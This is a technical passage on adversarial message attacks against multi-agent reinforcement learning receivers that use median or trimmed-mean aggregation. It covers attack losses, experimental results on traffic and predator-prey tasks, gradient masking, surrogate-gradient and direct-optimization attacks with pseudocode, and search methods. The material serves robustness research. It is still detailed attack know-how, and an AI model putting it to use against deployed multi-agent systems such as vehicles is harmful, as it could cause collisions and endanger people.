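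To make the receiver take a chosen action $t$, the attacker can maximize $\log p_t$, whose gradient is $\nabla\ell_t - \sum_a p_a\nabla\ell_a$. If the receiver is almost certain of $a_0$, this is approximately $\nabla\ell_t - \nabla\ell_{a_0}$, so the cross-entropy gradient remains useful. It fades only as $t$ becomes nearly certain, when the attack has already succeeded. For a deterministic receiver, Sun and colleagues instead use a targeted margin, the probability of $t$ minus the highest probability of any other action. Because this margin uses probabilities, its gradient can vanish when the receiver is very confident.

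The running example shows the difference when stopping has a score of 0 and going has a score of $10(y-0.55)$. Multiplying both scores by 1,000 leaves the car's decision unchanged for every possible aggregate but makes the car far more confident. The table shows the gradient with respect to $y$ at the honest median, computed in the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use.

| Loss the attacker maximizes | Original scores | Scores × 1,000 |
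| --- | --- | --- |
| Untargeted cross-entropy, $-\log p_{\text{stop}}$ | 3.8 | 0 |
| Logit margin, $\ell_{\text{go}}-\ell_{\text{stop}}$ | 10 | 10,000 |
| Targeted cross-entropy, $\log p_{\text{go}}$ | 6.2 | 10,000 |

The second receiver is no more robust than the first, but an attack with untargeted cross-entropy would fail against it. Croce and Hein saw the same effect in an image classifier whose gradients were almost all zero. When they divided its scores by a constant, which does not change its decisions, the same attack caused many more errors.

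The margin still grows and shrinks with the scores, so they propose dividing it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. This "difference of logits ratio" doesn't depend on scale. Across 43 image classifiers, average accuracy under their attack was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin and 48.5% with the ratio, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The ratio requires at least three actions, so it can't be used for Traffic Junction, where cars only go or stop. Dividing by the gap between the two scores instead would give −1 for every aggregate that leaves the action unchanged, so there would be no gradient.

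Choosing a target also lets the attacker consider how harmful the new action is. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an agent has a worst action, the one with the lowest Q-value, whereas an image has no "worst" wrong label. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the future reward it will get after taking an action. They therefore make the action with the lowest Q-value more likely, because just making the best action less likely might shift the probability to an action that is almost as good.

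### Losses for continuous actions

Some receivers output a number, such as a steering angle, instead of choosing from a list. The attacker can then pick a target action $\hat a$ and minimize the distance $\lVert\pi(o,z)-\hat a\rVert$. If the policy outputs a normal distribution over actions, Sun and colleagues suggest minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between it and a normal distribution centered on the target.

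An attacker without a target action can maximize the distance from the original action. The squared distance $\lVert\pi(o,z)-\pi(o,z_0)\rVert^2$ has zero gradient at $z_0$, where it is smallest, so an attack that starts from the honest aggregate gets stuck unless it takes a small random step first. Gradients can also become tiny when a network uses a function such as tanh to keep actions between −1 and 1. At an output of 0.999, the slope of tanh is only 0.002. Measuring the distance before tanh avoids this.

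An objective based only on how far the action moves gives the same score to steering left or right by the same amount, though only one may cause a crash. An attacker can instead use a critic, a network that estimates the value of each action, to find the aggregate that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value. The Robust Sarsa attack in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) trains its own critic for this purpose and discourages sharp changes in estimated value for small changes in the action.

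### A test on communicating teams

Standen and colleagues compared several of these losses on teams that exchange messages. Their white-box attacker uses projected gradient descent to alter some of the messages reaching one agent. At each step, it computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the messages and moves them a short distance in the direction that most improves the attack. If a message's total change exceeds the limit of 1, the attacker reduces the change to fit within it. Each attack takes 20 steps of size 0.1.

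The agents learned by Q-learning, so their scores are Q-values. Besides the untargeted loss, Standen and colleagues tried two of their own. The maximum loss raises the probability of the action with the lowest Q-value, much as Pattanaik and colleagues do. The formula printed for it contains the largest difference in Q-values instead of the worst action's Q-value and so doesn't match this description. The weighted loss raises the probability of every inferior action in proportion to how much worse it is:

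$$L_w = \sum_a w_a \log p_a, \qquad w_a = \frac{\max_b Q(b) - Q(a)}{\sum_c \big(\max_b Q(b) - Q(c)\big)} .$$

If three actions have Q-values 5, 4 and −5, their weights are 0, 1/11 and 10/11. The attack mostly pushes the agent toward the worst action but gives some weight to the middle one, which may be easier to induce.

The attacker also uses the gradient of its loss, which Standen and colleagues call the Jacobian, to choose what to attack. For each message, it sums the absolute values of the gradient over the message's elements. For each agent, it then selects the $k$ messages with the largest totals, and it targets the agent whose $k$ totals have the largest sum. It attacks only when that sum exceeds a threshold, set so that it attacks at about 25%, 50% or 75% of timesteps.

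They compared this method with six existing rules for timing attacks on single agents, which they extended to choose the victim as well. These baselines used the untargeted loss and picked messages at random. The test environments were a navigation game, two versions of Predator-Prey, and two versions of Traffic Junction. The small Traffic Junction had up to five cars and one intersection, and the large one had up to 20 cars and four intersections. One set of teams shared their complete observations, and the other used RIAL, a method in which agents learn which of a few fixed messages to send.

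Standen and colleagues tested their attack in 30 scenarios, which covered two communication methods and three attack frequencies. They report that it had the greatest impact in half of the scenarios, where it improved on the baselines by an average of 42%.

### Flips without damage

The largest differences appeared in the large Traffic Junction with shared observations. The table gives results at an attack frequency of 50%. "Gradient size" is Standen and colleagues' own selection rule. "Q-value gap" picks the car and timestep with the largest difference between the highest and lowest Q-values.

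| Loss | How the attacker picks the car and timestep | Messages | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | – | – | −28.2 |
| Untargeted | Ratio of highest to lowest Q-value | random | −29.4 |
| Untargeted | Gradient size | random | −31.0 |
| Untargeted | Gradient size | ranked | −31.7 |
| Untargeted | Q-value gap | random | −188.7 |
| Weighted | Gradient size | ranked | −210.6 |
| Weighted | Gradient size | random | −219.6 |

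The ratio baseline changed the victim's action at every attacked timestep, but average collisions per episode rose only from 0.14 to 0.16. The Q-value gap baseline changed 96% of attacked actions and caused 15 collisions. Ranking the two attacks by action changes alone would put them in the wrong order.

A plausible explanation for the gap is that the untargeted loss led the attacker to cars and moments where the choice of action hardly mattered. The loss can't have caused the gap by leading victims to choose harmless alternatives, as it might with more actions, because a car has only two actions and flipping one always produces the other.

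The gradients for two actions support this. Let $a_0$ be the preferred action, $b$ the other one, and $\Delta = Q(a_0)-Q(b)$ the gap between them. The weighted loss gives all its weight to $b$ and becomes $\log p_b$, so the gradients are

$$\nabla L_{\text{untargeted}} = (1-p_{a_0})\,\nabla\big(Q(b)-Q(a_0)\big), \qquad \nabla L_w = p_{a_0}\,\nabla\big(Q(b)-Q(a_0)\big).$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the untargeted gradient is smaller by a factor of $e^{-\Delta}$. At a gap of 10, the penalty for one collision, it is about 22,000 times smaller. An attacker that looks for the largest untargeted gradient will therefore tend to pick cars with a small gap, which are nearly indifferent between going and stopping. The factor in the weighted gradient is always between 0.5 and 1, so an attacker that uses the weighted gradient mainly picks cars whose preference depends strongly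 on their messages.

The factor is the same for every message a car receives, so both losses rank its messages in the same order. That fits the small differences between random and ranked messages in the table. Both losses should also produce the same false messages if the code gives each step a fixed length, as is usual in such attacks, and the gradient hasn't been rounded to zero. The losses then differ mainly in the choice of car and timestep.

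The Q-value gap baseline is a good test of this explanation. Like the attack that reached only −31.0, it uses the untargeted loss and random messages, but it picks the cars and moments where the two actions differ most in value. The return fell to −188.7, so the untargeted loss could produce harmful messages once another rule had chosen where to use them. Vanishing gradients can't have seriously hindered making those messages, because the baseline still flipped 96% of the actions.

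The choice of car probably matters more than the choice of timestep. Even when the attacker attacked at 75% of timesteps, the untargeted loss with gradient-based selection lowered the return only to −31.2. Skipping a quarter of the timesteps could hardly have prevented so many collisions, but an attacker choosing one victim among as many as 20 cars can often pick one with no other car nearby. The small version has at most five cars, so fewer of them can be attacked harmlessly, and the losses differ much less. With attacks at 50% of timesteps, the return in that version fell from −1.33 to −7.48 with the untargeted loss and −8.77 with the weighted loss.

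The formulas also help explain why some baselines lowered the return so little. The ratio rule attacks when $\max Q/(1+\min Q)$ is large. All rewards in Traffic Junction are negative, and if the Q-values are below −1, a wider gap between them makes this ratio smaller. The rule then also favors cars whose actions have similar Q-values. Another baseline measures the skew of the Q-values as three times the difference between their mean and median, divided by their standard deviation. For any two unequal values, this skew is the same constant, so it can't distinguish dangerous moments from harmless ones. That baseline also flipped every attacked action, but it lowered the return only to −29.5.

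These are inferences from the formulas and the reported averages. A direct test would keep the attacked cars and timesteps fixed and change only the loss, or compare the Q-value gaps at the timesteps each attack selected.

### Results with more than two actions

Predator-Prey offers more actions, so which action replaces the original can matter. In the version with diagonal movement and shared observations, the clean return was 35.6. At a 50% attack frequency with ranked messages, the untargeted loss lowered it to 30.6, the maximum loss to 24.0 and the weighted loss to 21.7. The skew baseline flipped 99% of attacked actions but lowered the return only to 27.1, while the weighted attack flipped 89% and lowered the return further.

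In the version without diagonal movement, the untargeted loss was slightly more effective than the others. It lowered the return from 42.4 to 34.2, compared with 34.6 for the maximum loss and 35.7 for the weighted loss. Aiming for worse actions therefore isn't always an advantage. It may make the action harder to flip, and the agent's Q-values may rank the worst actions incorrectly.

Some results suggest that the agents' Q-values were often wrong. In the navigation game with shared observations, agents earned an average return of 1.56 without an attack. At an attack frequency of 25%, seven of the eight attacks in the main comparison increased that return, one of them to 2.04. Attacks also improved some results for RIAL teams in every environment. Standen and colleagues conclude that the agents were not as well trained as their method assumes, since a malicious action could not improve the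 return of an agent that already acted optimally. When agents don't act optimally, the action with the lowest Q-value may not be the most harmful one, so an attacker that wants to lower the return has to check the actual return.

### Attacks on learned messages

RIAL teams were much harder to disrupt. In the large Traffic Junction, the most damaging attack lowered their return only from −25.8 to −32.8, compared with −261.1 for the most damaging attack on shared observations. Most attacks there flipped between 0% and 2% of the actions they targeted. No attack significantly changed the number of prey caught in Predator-Prey or the number of collisions in the small Traffic Junction, but some lowered the return by making the team slower. In diagonal Predator-Prey, for example, the maximum loss reduced the return from 35.5 to 29.7 at the highest attack frequency.

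The limit on message changes may be one reason. Each RIAL message in these experiments is a pair of numbers, such as (1, 1) or (1, −1). These two are a distance of 2 apart, so an attacker that can move a message by at most 1 can't turn one into the other. Standen and colleagues suggest that a receiver could replace each invalid message with the nearest valid one, which would undo small changes and force the attacker to replace whole messages. An attacker without a distance limit could do that easily, so these results don't show that RIAL is safe from arbitrary false messages.

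RIAL agents may also rely less on their messages. An agent that had learned to ignore its teammates' messages would show the same low flip rates. Comparing RIAL agents with agents trained without communication would help separate the two explanations.

None of the receivers in these experiments used a median or trimmed mean. Each message was a separate part of the network's input, and Standen and colleagues tested only undefended agents. Their results show how far action flips and lost return can diverge, but they don't measure how much damage would remain after robust aggregation.

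A median would block some changes to RIAL-style messages and let others through. Suppose that two of four honest senders send 1 in some coordinate, the other two send −1, and the compromised sender's true value is 1. The median then equals the compromised sender's value whenever that value is between −1 and 1, so lowering it from 1 to 0 also lowers the median to 0, which five honest senders would never produce. If three of the honest senders send 1, the median stays at 1 whatever the compromised sender does.

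## Computing gradients through a median or trimmed mean

The losses for changing an action are functions of the aggregate, but the attacker controls only messages. A gradient attack therefore has to carry the gradient back through the aggregator. For a loss $L$ and coordinate $k$ of the message from sender $j$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{j,k}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}\cdot\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial m_{j,k}} .$$

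The first factor comes from ordinary backpropagation through the receiver policy. The second depends only on the aggregator. For the mean, it is always $1/n$. For the median with odd $n$, it is 1 if $m_{j,k}$ is the middle value and 0 otherwise. For the trimmed mean, it is $1/(n-2b)$ if the rule keeps $m_{j,k}$ and 0 otherwise.

These are the true derivatives wherever no two values are equal. A small change to a value far from the middle doesn't move the median, so a gradient of 0 is correct. But the gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and the attacker can make large ones.

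### Two starting points

In the running example, the honest senders' first coordinates are 0, 1, 3 and 4, and the compromised sender can move the median anywhere from 1 to 3. If the attacker starts its search from the extreme message (10, 10), the median is (3, 0.6). The car from the previous section goes when the second coordinate exceeds 0.55, so this starting message would already succeed, by luck.

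In the next example, a car goes only when the first coordinate, $z_1$, is below 1.5, with a logit margin of $10(1.5 - z_1)$. Without an attack, $z_1=2$ and the car stops. The table compares starting the attack from the compromised sender's true message with starting it from (10, 10).

| Start | Aggregator | $z_1$ | Margin | Gradient with respect to the false first coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
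| (2, 0.5) | Median | 2 | −5 | −10 |
| (2, 0.5) | Trimmed mean, $b=1$ | 2 | −5 | −3.3 |
| (10, 10) | Median | 3 | −15 | 0 |
| (10, 10) | Trimmed mean, $b=1$ | 2.67 | −11.7 | 0 |

Starting from (2, 0.5), the attacker follows the gradient by lowering the first coordinate. With steps of 0.1, the attack on the median succeeds at the sixth step, when that coordinate reaches 1.4. The attack on the trimmed mean needs 16 steps, because the coordinate has to fall below 0.5 to bring the average of the three kept values below 1.5.

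An attack that starts from (10, 10) never moves, so it fails no matter how many steps it runs, even though sending 1.4 to the median or 0.4 to the trimmed mean makes the car go.

### Why this is gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a defense lacks useful gradients, so gradient attacks fail even though harmful inputs exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine image-classifier defenses published at one conference with claims of white-box robustness. Seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks that worked around the missing gradients broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

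One cause they describe is a defense that unintentionally breaks gradient descent by using differentiable operations whose gradients don't lead to the highest loss. The median fits this description well, because designers chose it to limit the influence of outliers and its flat regions are a side effect.

Masking can make a comparison between aggregators wrong. Suppose the receiver clips the first coordinate of every message to between 0 and 4. The car is then safe if it uses a mean, which can't fall below 1.6, but not if it uses a median, which the attacker can lower to 1. A gradient attack that starts at 4 fails against both, so an experimenter who relied on it would rate the two aggregators equally robust.

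A gradient of zero can also mean that the attacker is powerless, as when all honest senders agree on a coordinate. The width of the reachable interval, unlike the gradient alone, distinguishes this case from one where the attacker can still change the aggregate.

### Ties, even numbers of messages and several compromised senders

When the false value equals an honest one, the median may have no single derivative. If the attacker sends 3 in the first coordinate, the values are 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4. Lowering the false 3 lowers the median at the same rate, but raising it does nothing. Software has to choose a convention. It might give the whole gradient to the honest 3, which makes the attack's first step 0, give it all to the false 3, which makes the step full-sized, or split it evenly, which makes the step half-sized.

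Exact ties are likely in team messages. Silent agents may contribute vectors of zeros, agents that choose from a few fixed messages often send the same one, and clipping puts many values at the edge of the range. An attack that clips its message to the reachable interval also creates a tie whenever the message reaches an endpoint. Adding a tiny random amount to the false value before each gradient computation avoids most of these problems.

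For even $n$, the gradient depends on how the code defines the median. If the code takes the lower middle value, that value gets a gradient of 1. If it averages the two middle values, each gets 1/2. Averaging makes the gradient smaller but widens the range of false values that give the attacker a nonzero gradient. With honest values 0, 1 and 4 and one compromised sender, the averaged median is $(1+m)/2$ for every false value $m$ from 0 to 4, so the gradient is 1/2 over that range. The lower middle value changes with $m$ only when $m$ is between 0 and 1.

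A gradient-based attack with several compromised senders can stall even when one of their values starts as the median. Suppose three honest senders send 0, 3 and 4, and two compromised senders send 1 and 2. The median is 2, so only the sender of 2 receives a gradient. An attacker seeking a higher median raises that value until it passes 3. The median is then the honest 3, and neither compromised sender receives a gradient, even though the median would be 4 if both sent 5.

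The remedy is to have all compromised senders send the same value $t$ and to optimize $t$. The gradient with respect to $t$ is the sum of the gradients at the copies. For the median, this sum is 1 whenever $t$ is strictly inside the reachable interval, whether the software splits the gradient between tied copies or gives it all to one. For the trimmed mean, it is $f/(n-2b)$ when all $f$ copies are in the kept range.

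### Starting inside the kept range

The remedy that takes the least computation is to start the attack where the gradient isn't zero. An attacker that sees the honest messages can sort their values in each coordinate and start its own value between the two that bound the median's interval, or inside the range that the trimmed mean keeps.

The table makes the compromised sender's true message look like a more reliable starting point than it is, because in the running example that message happened to be the median in both coordinates. If the attacker had instead taken over the sender of (0, 0.6), the median would have been (2, 0.5), which matches neither of that sender's values. An attack on the median starting from that sender's true message would have stalled at once, even though the attacker could have moved the median anywhere in [2, 3] × [0.3, 0.5].

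If nine messages are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, any given message is the median in a coordinate with probability 1/9. An attack that starts from a true message of 50 coordinates would receive a gradient in five or six of them on average. With a trimmed mean and $b=1$, a message survives trimming in a coordinate with probability 7/9, so the attack would receive a gradient in about 39 coordinates on average. Masking is therefore a much smaller problem for a lightly trimmed mean than for a median.

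An attack that starts where the gradient is nonzero can still step out of that region later. In the running example, the median responds to the false first coordinate only when it is between 1 and 3. If a receiver changed its action only when the aggregate was between 1.4 and 1.6, a step of 1.5 from 2 would skip that band and land at 0.5, where the gradient is zero. The attack would need smaller steps or a fresh start to find a value that changes the action.

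### Replacing the gradient but not the aggregator

Athalye and colleagues attack defenses that lack usable gradients with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). BPDA runs the real defense in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it replaces the layer that lacks a usable gradient with a similar differentiable function, which supplies a surrogate gradient. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA can also help when the layer is already differentiable, and the median is differentiable almost everywhere.

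The simplest replacement for an image filter in the backward pass is the identity function, because a filtered image resembles the original. *advertorch v0.1* (2019), a software library for attacks, provides a wrapper that keeps a defense's forward pass and takes the backward pass from any function the user supplies. The identity doesn't directly fit an aggregator, which turns $n$ messages into one. The mean is a natural substitute, and gives every compromised message a gradient of $1/n$ times the policy's gradient.

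One attack step then works as follows:

1. Compute the real median from the honest and false messages.
2. Compute the policy's gradient at that median.
3. Pass this gradient to each compromised message as if the aggregator had been a mean.
4. Move the false messages, and project them back into whatever limits apply.

When the attacker starts from (10, 10), the real median is still (3, 0.6), but the surrogate gradient now points toward a lower first coordinate. With steps of 0.1, the margin stays at −15 while that coordinate falls from 10 to 3. The margin then rises, and the car goes at step 86. An attack limited to 20 steps would stop with the first coordinate at 8 and appear to have failed. Clipping the starting message to the honest range, which lowers its first coordinate to 4, cuts the number of steps to 26.

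Athalye and colleagues also find that BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary gradient attack, in their case because each surrogate gradient is slightly wrong. Raising a received value never lowers a median or trimmed mean, so if the mean's gradient is the surrogate, it points the right way or has no effect in each coordinate.

The surrogate gradient can still waste a limited budget on coordinates that don't affect the aggregate. Suppose a message has 50 coordinates and the attacker may move it by a Euclidean distance of 1, but only five coordinates can affect the median. If the policy is equally sensitive to all 50, the surrogate moves each by 0.14. Changing only the five useful coordinates would move each by 0.45. An attacker that sees the honest messages can avoid this waste by setting the surrogate gradient to zero wherever the permitted change can't influence the aggregate.

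*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) used a similar idea against a graph network that filters its connections through a low-rank approximation, which keeps only a matrix's dominant patterns. The filter's gradients were very unstable, so the attack replaced the filter with fixed weights that estimated how much of each changed connection would survive it. The attack then favored changes that would reach the network.

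Using the mean in the forward pass as well can make the attack miss its target. For example, to make the first coordinate of the aggregate 2.5, an attacker using the mean would send a false value of 4.5, but the real median would then be 3. Athalye and colleagues report that replacing a layer in both passes was completely ineffective against one defense and many times less effective against another.

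A surrogate can also weaken an attack on a layer whose true gradient works. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared the true gradient with a surrogate that used the identity function for part of the backward pass, on image classifiers modeled on the retina and visual cortex. The true gradient always did better, though the test used only two images. Running both attacks and keeping the more successful result takes twice as much computation but avoids having to guess which gradient will work better.

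### Softening the median

Another approach replaces the sharp choice of a middle value with a weighted average that changes smoothly. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, define a Soft Median in this way. Let $\bar z$ be the coordinate-wise median of $n$ messages with $d$ coordinates. The Soft Median is

$$z_{\text{soft}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i m_i, \qquad s_i=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert m_i-\bar z\rVert/(T\sqrt d)\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\!\big(-\lVert m_j-\bar z\rVert/(T\sqrt d)\big)} .$$

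Messages closer to the median get larger weights, and the temperature $T$ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. As $T$ grows, the weights become equal and the result approaches the mean. As $T$ approaches 0, the result approaches the message nearest to $\bar z$.

That message needn't resemble the coordinate-wise median. For (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is the origin and all three messages are equally far from it, so the Soft Median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) at every temperature. A weighted average always lies in the convex hull of the messages, but the coordinate-wise median can lie outside it, as it does here. An attack that replaces the median with the Soft Median can't represent such medians, some of which may be unfamiliar to the receiver.

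Applying the formula to each coordinate separately solves this problem, because the result then approaches the coordinate-wise median as $T$ falls to 0. This method closely resembles differentiable sorting, which replaces the hard ordering of a list with smooth weights. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) reports that a coordinate-wise median based on soft sorting was too slow for repeated use in graph networks. A receiver that combines nine messages once per time step has far less to compute.

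The choice of temperature is harder. For a false value $m$ that lies beyond both the real median and the soft one, the gradient in a single coordinate is

$$\frac{\partial z_{\text{soft}}}{\partial m} = s\left(1-\frac{|m-z_{\text{soft}}|}{T}\right),$$

where $s$ is the weight of the false value. When $m$ is more than $T$ away from the soft median, this is negative. Moving the false value farther out reduces its weight so much that the soft median moves back toward the honest values. The table applies the formula to the first coordinate of the running example when the attacker sends 10.

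| Temperature $T$ | Soft median | Gradient with respect to the false value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (real median) | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.97 | −0.004 |
| 5 | 2.87 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 3.13 | 0.04 |
| Infinite (mean) | 3.6 | 0.2 |

To make the car go, the attacker needs to lower the aggregate. At temperatures $T=1$ and $T=5$, following the gradient raises the attacker's false value above 10, away from every message that would work. At $T=10$, the gradient has the right sign. The soft median is closest to the real one at $T=1$, where its gradient has the wrong sign, so a close match between outputs doesn't guarantee a helpful gradient.

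One solution is to start with a temperature larger than the distance between the false value and the honest ones, then lower it as the attack proceeds. The temperature schedule needs tuning, and the attacker has to test the resulting messages against the real median, because they may succeed only against a high-temperature approximation.

If a receiver uses a Soft Median as its actual aggregator, it has a true gradient everywhere except at isolated points, but that gradient could still be too small to use. In the running example, the formula for whole messages gives (10, 10) a weight of about $4\times10^{-18}$ at a temperature of 0.2, one of the values that Geisler and colleagues typically chose for small graphs. The message's gradient is similarly tiny, so the attack stalls almost as completely as with a hard median.

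Mujkanovic and colleagues faced a related problem when they attacked a graph network that aggregates with a Soft Median. The network computed distances only to a node's existing neighbors, so possible new connections had zero gradient. During the attack, they computed distances to all nodes and started from a strong perturbation found against an undefended network. Their general rule is to change or remove obstructive components only while searching for a perturbation, and to evaluate the final one on the intact defense.

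### Optimizing the aggregate directly

An attacker that sees the honest messages doesn't need to differentiate the aggregator. It can compute the box of reachable aggregates, use the policy's gradient to search that box for a harmful one, and then find messages that produce it.

Athalye and colleagues use a similar change of variables, called reparameterization, to attack defenses that transform an input through a long optimization loop. They search only among inputs that the defense leaves unchanged, so they never need its gradient. Similarly, when $n$ is odd and every compromised sender sends the same vector $z$ from the box, the median is exactly $z$.

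For the trimmed mean with $b=1$ and one compromised sender, the earlier formula for hitting a target applies. In the running example, a first coordinate of 1.4 requires a false value of $3\times1.4-(1+3)=0.2$. With more compromised senders, all of them can send a common value, which the attacker finds by bisection. The attacker starts with the interval between the lowest and highest honest values and repeatedly halves it, keeping the half that can produce the target. This converges because the trimmed mean rises continuously with the common value. Thirty halvings shrink the interval by a factor of about a billion.

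The following pseudocode carries out the complete attack for one decision, assuming that $f<h$ for the median or $f\le b$ for the trimmed mean.

```
INPUT   honest messages, true messages of the f compromised senders,
        real aggregator A with its conventions for b and even n,
        observation o, policy logits l(o, z),
        steps S, relative step size e, restarts R

z0 = A(honest messages, true messages of compromised senders)
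a0 = action with the largest logit at z0

for each coordinate k:
    compute the reachable interval [low[k], high[k]]

best_margin = -infinity
for restart = 1 to R:
    if restart = 1:  z = z0
    else:            z = random point in the box

    z_top = z;  top = -infinity
    for step = 0 to S:
        margin = max over a != a0 of l_a(o, z)  -  l_a0(o, z)
        if margin > top:  top = margin;  z_top = z
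        if step < S:
            g = gradient of margin with respect to z
            for each coordinate k:
                z[k] = z[k] + e * (high[k] - low[k]) * sign(g[k])
                z[k] = clip z[k] to [low[k], high[k]]     # projection

    M = f messages that produce z_top
        # median, odd n: every compromised sender sends z_top
        # trimmed mean: find a common value in each coordinate by bisection
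        # averaged median, even n: use the construction for that convention

    z_real = A(honest messages, M)           # unmodified aggregator
    real_margin = margin computed at z_real  # unmodified policy
    if real_margin > best_margin:
        best_margin = real_margin;  best_M = M

action = action the real receiver takes after receiving best_M
RETURN best_M, best_margin, and whether action != a0
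```

The step size is a fraction $e$ of each interval's width, so with $e=0.05$, 20 steps can cross the box whatever units the messages use. The attack keeps the best aggregate it has visited, because the last one may be worse. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the policy, and computing the box takes only one sort per coordinate.

Rounding can shift the recovered aggregate slightly, and a mistake about $b$ or even $n$ can shift it a lot. The final evaluation catches both if it uses the receiver's own code and number format.

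Direct optimization removes only the masking caused by the aggregator. The policy may still have flat regions and local maxima, so the attack restarts from random points. A failed search doesn't prove that the box contains no harmful aggregate.

The method also relies on the box being correct, and limiting how far each false message may be from the true one can change the box. Suppose each coordinate may change by at most 1. Against the trimmed mean, the attack above would break this limit, because it would send 0 instead of the true value, 2, to make the aggregate's first coordinate as low as possible. With one compromised sender and a separate limit on each coordinate, the attacker can recompute the intervals. If the limit is on the Euclidean distance between the false and true messages, it is easier to optimize the messages directly with a surrogate gradient and project them back within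 the limit after each step.

An attacker that can't see the honest messages can't compute the exact box, but it could draw many plausible sets of honest messages from a simulator or past episodes and maximize the average margin over them. Athalye and colleagues average gradients in the same way to attack defenses that randomize their inputs. For a median, averaging also reduces masking, because a false value that is the median in a tenth of the draws receives a gradient from those draws. An extreme value such as 10 may still receive none.

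### Checks that expose a failed attack

It is useful to record the policy's gradient with respect to the aggregate, the gradient that reaches the compromised messages, and the width of the reachable interval at each step. Comparing them coordinate by coordinate shows where most problems are.

| Gradient at the aggregate | Gradient at the messages | Interval width | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
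| Not zero | Zero | Positive | The aggregator masks the gradient |
| Not zero | Zero | Zero | The attacker has no influence on this coordinate |
| Zero | Zero | Positive | The policy or loss is flat here, or the policy ignores this coordinate |

The gradient at the messages has to be the true gradient. A surrogate gradient is nonzero even when the attacker has no influence, so its size is not evidence that the receiver is vulnerable.

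Running more steps helps an attack that is still moving, such as the surrogate attack from (10, 10), which needs 86 steps, but it can't help an attack whose gradient is exactly zero. Trying different starting points is a better test in that case. If success varies greatly between starts, the result from any one of them is weak evidence about the receiver.

Athalye and colleagues list several other warning signs:

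- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without gradients does better than a white-box gradient attack.
- Random sampling finds harmful inputs that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger limit on perturbations doesn't increase success.
- An attack without any limit succeeds less than 100% of the time.

The last two need adjusting for robust aggregators, because an attacker who controls a fraction of the messages below the breakdown point can move the aggregate only within a bounded range. In the running example, raising the limit from 10 to 1,000 changes nothing, and an unlimited attack may fall short of 100% success even when it is implemented correctly.

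The number of compromised senders, $f$, is a better budget to increase. Taking over another honest sender can't reduce what the attacker can achieve, since that sender can still send its true message. If measured success falls as $f$ rises on the same decisions, the search has failed somewhere. Once compromised senders form a majority, they can set the median to any vector the protocol permits. The attack should then succeed as often as a search over all permitted aggregates. That rate may still be below 100%, because messages can't change the action of a receiver that ignores them.

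Athalye and colleagues suggest at least $10^5$ samples for random search. Sampling aggregates from the box takes less compute and is more informative than sampling messages, most of which may produce the same few aggregates. In the running example, the aggregates in a quarter of the median's box make the car go, so ten random points all miss that quarter about 6% of the time.

In many dimensions, random search is a much weaker check. Suppose the margin depends equally on 50 coordinates whose intervals have the same width. The margin at the most harmful corner is then about 12 standard deviations from its mean over random points. A gradient attack that does no better than random sampling in such a box has almost certainly failed, but if neither finds a harmful aggregate, one may still exist.

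## Search without gradients, and attacks planned over an episode

When a gradient attack fails, the attacker doesn't know whether the reachable box contains a harmful aggregate. Other search methods need only the receiver's outputs, and if the receiver's network is small, an exact solver can prove that no harmful aggregate exists. These methods search the box for the point with the largest logit margin at a single decision. An attacker that wants to lower the return must also decide which actions to cause and when, which is itself a reinforcement learning problem.

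### Searching the box

The simplest method is to compute the margin at every corner of the box. There are $2^d$ corners, where $d$ now counts only the coordinates the attacker can influence. With $d=10$ there are 1,024 corners, but with $d=50$ there are about $10^{15}$, and checking them all would take 36 years at a million evaluations per second.

If the logits are linear in the aggregate, the largest margin is at a corner, and the attacker can find it without checking every corner. For each alternative action, the attacker moves each coordinate to whichever end of its interval raises that action's score relative to the original action's.

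Most receivers aren't linear, and then the corners can all be harmless while the interior isn't. Suppose a car goes only when the first coordinate is close to 1.5, with the margin

$$1 - 10\max(0,\,z_1-1.5) - 10\max(0,\,1.5-z_1).$$

Two ReLUs, network units that output $\max(0,x)$ for input $x$, can compute this. In the running example, the attacker can move the median's first coordinate anywhere from 1 to 3. The margin is −4 at one end and −14 at the other, so checking only the corners finds no successful attack. But any value between 1.4 and 1.6 makes the car go.

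Random search would find that band easily because it fills a tenth of the box, but random search is much weaker in many dimensions. If a flip requires 20 coordinates to be in the upper halves of their intervals, only about one random point in a million succeeds.

Evolutionary search handles this case better if the margin rises with each of the 20 coordinates that is in place. It starts with random aggregates, keeps those with the highest margins, and creates new ones by mixing their coordinates and adding small random changes. An aggregate with 12 of the 20 coordinates in place therefore survives and can improve. The attacker needs access to the margin for this. If it sees only which action the receiver takes, it cannot rank the unsuccessful aggregates, and the search is random until one succeeds.

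Branch and bound is an exact method that divides the problem into cases, computes an upper bound on the margin in each, and discards every case whose bound is negative. *When to Trust AI* (2023) describes two ways to divide the problem, either cutting up the input region or splitting a ReLU according to whether its input is positive. *Fast and Complete* (2020) splits ReLUs and stops when it finds a harmful input or when its bounds prove that none exists.

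Cutting up the box works well for the car above. Over the whole interval from 1 to 3, simple interval arithmetic bounds the margin by 1, which doesn't show whether a flip exists. The search then cuts the interval at 2. In the upper half, the first ReLU outputs at least 0.5, so the margin is at most −4 and the search discards that half. In the lower half, the bound is still 1, but testing the midpoint, 1.5, reveals the flip.

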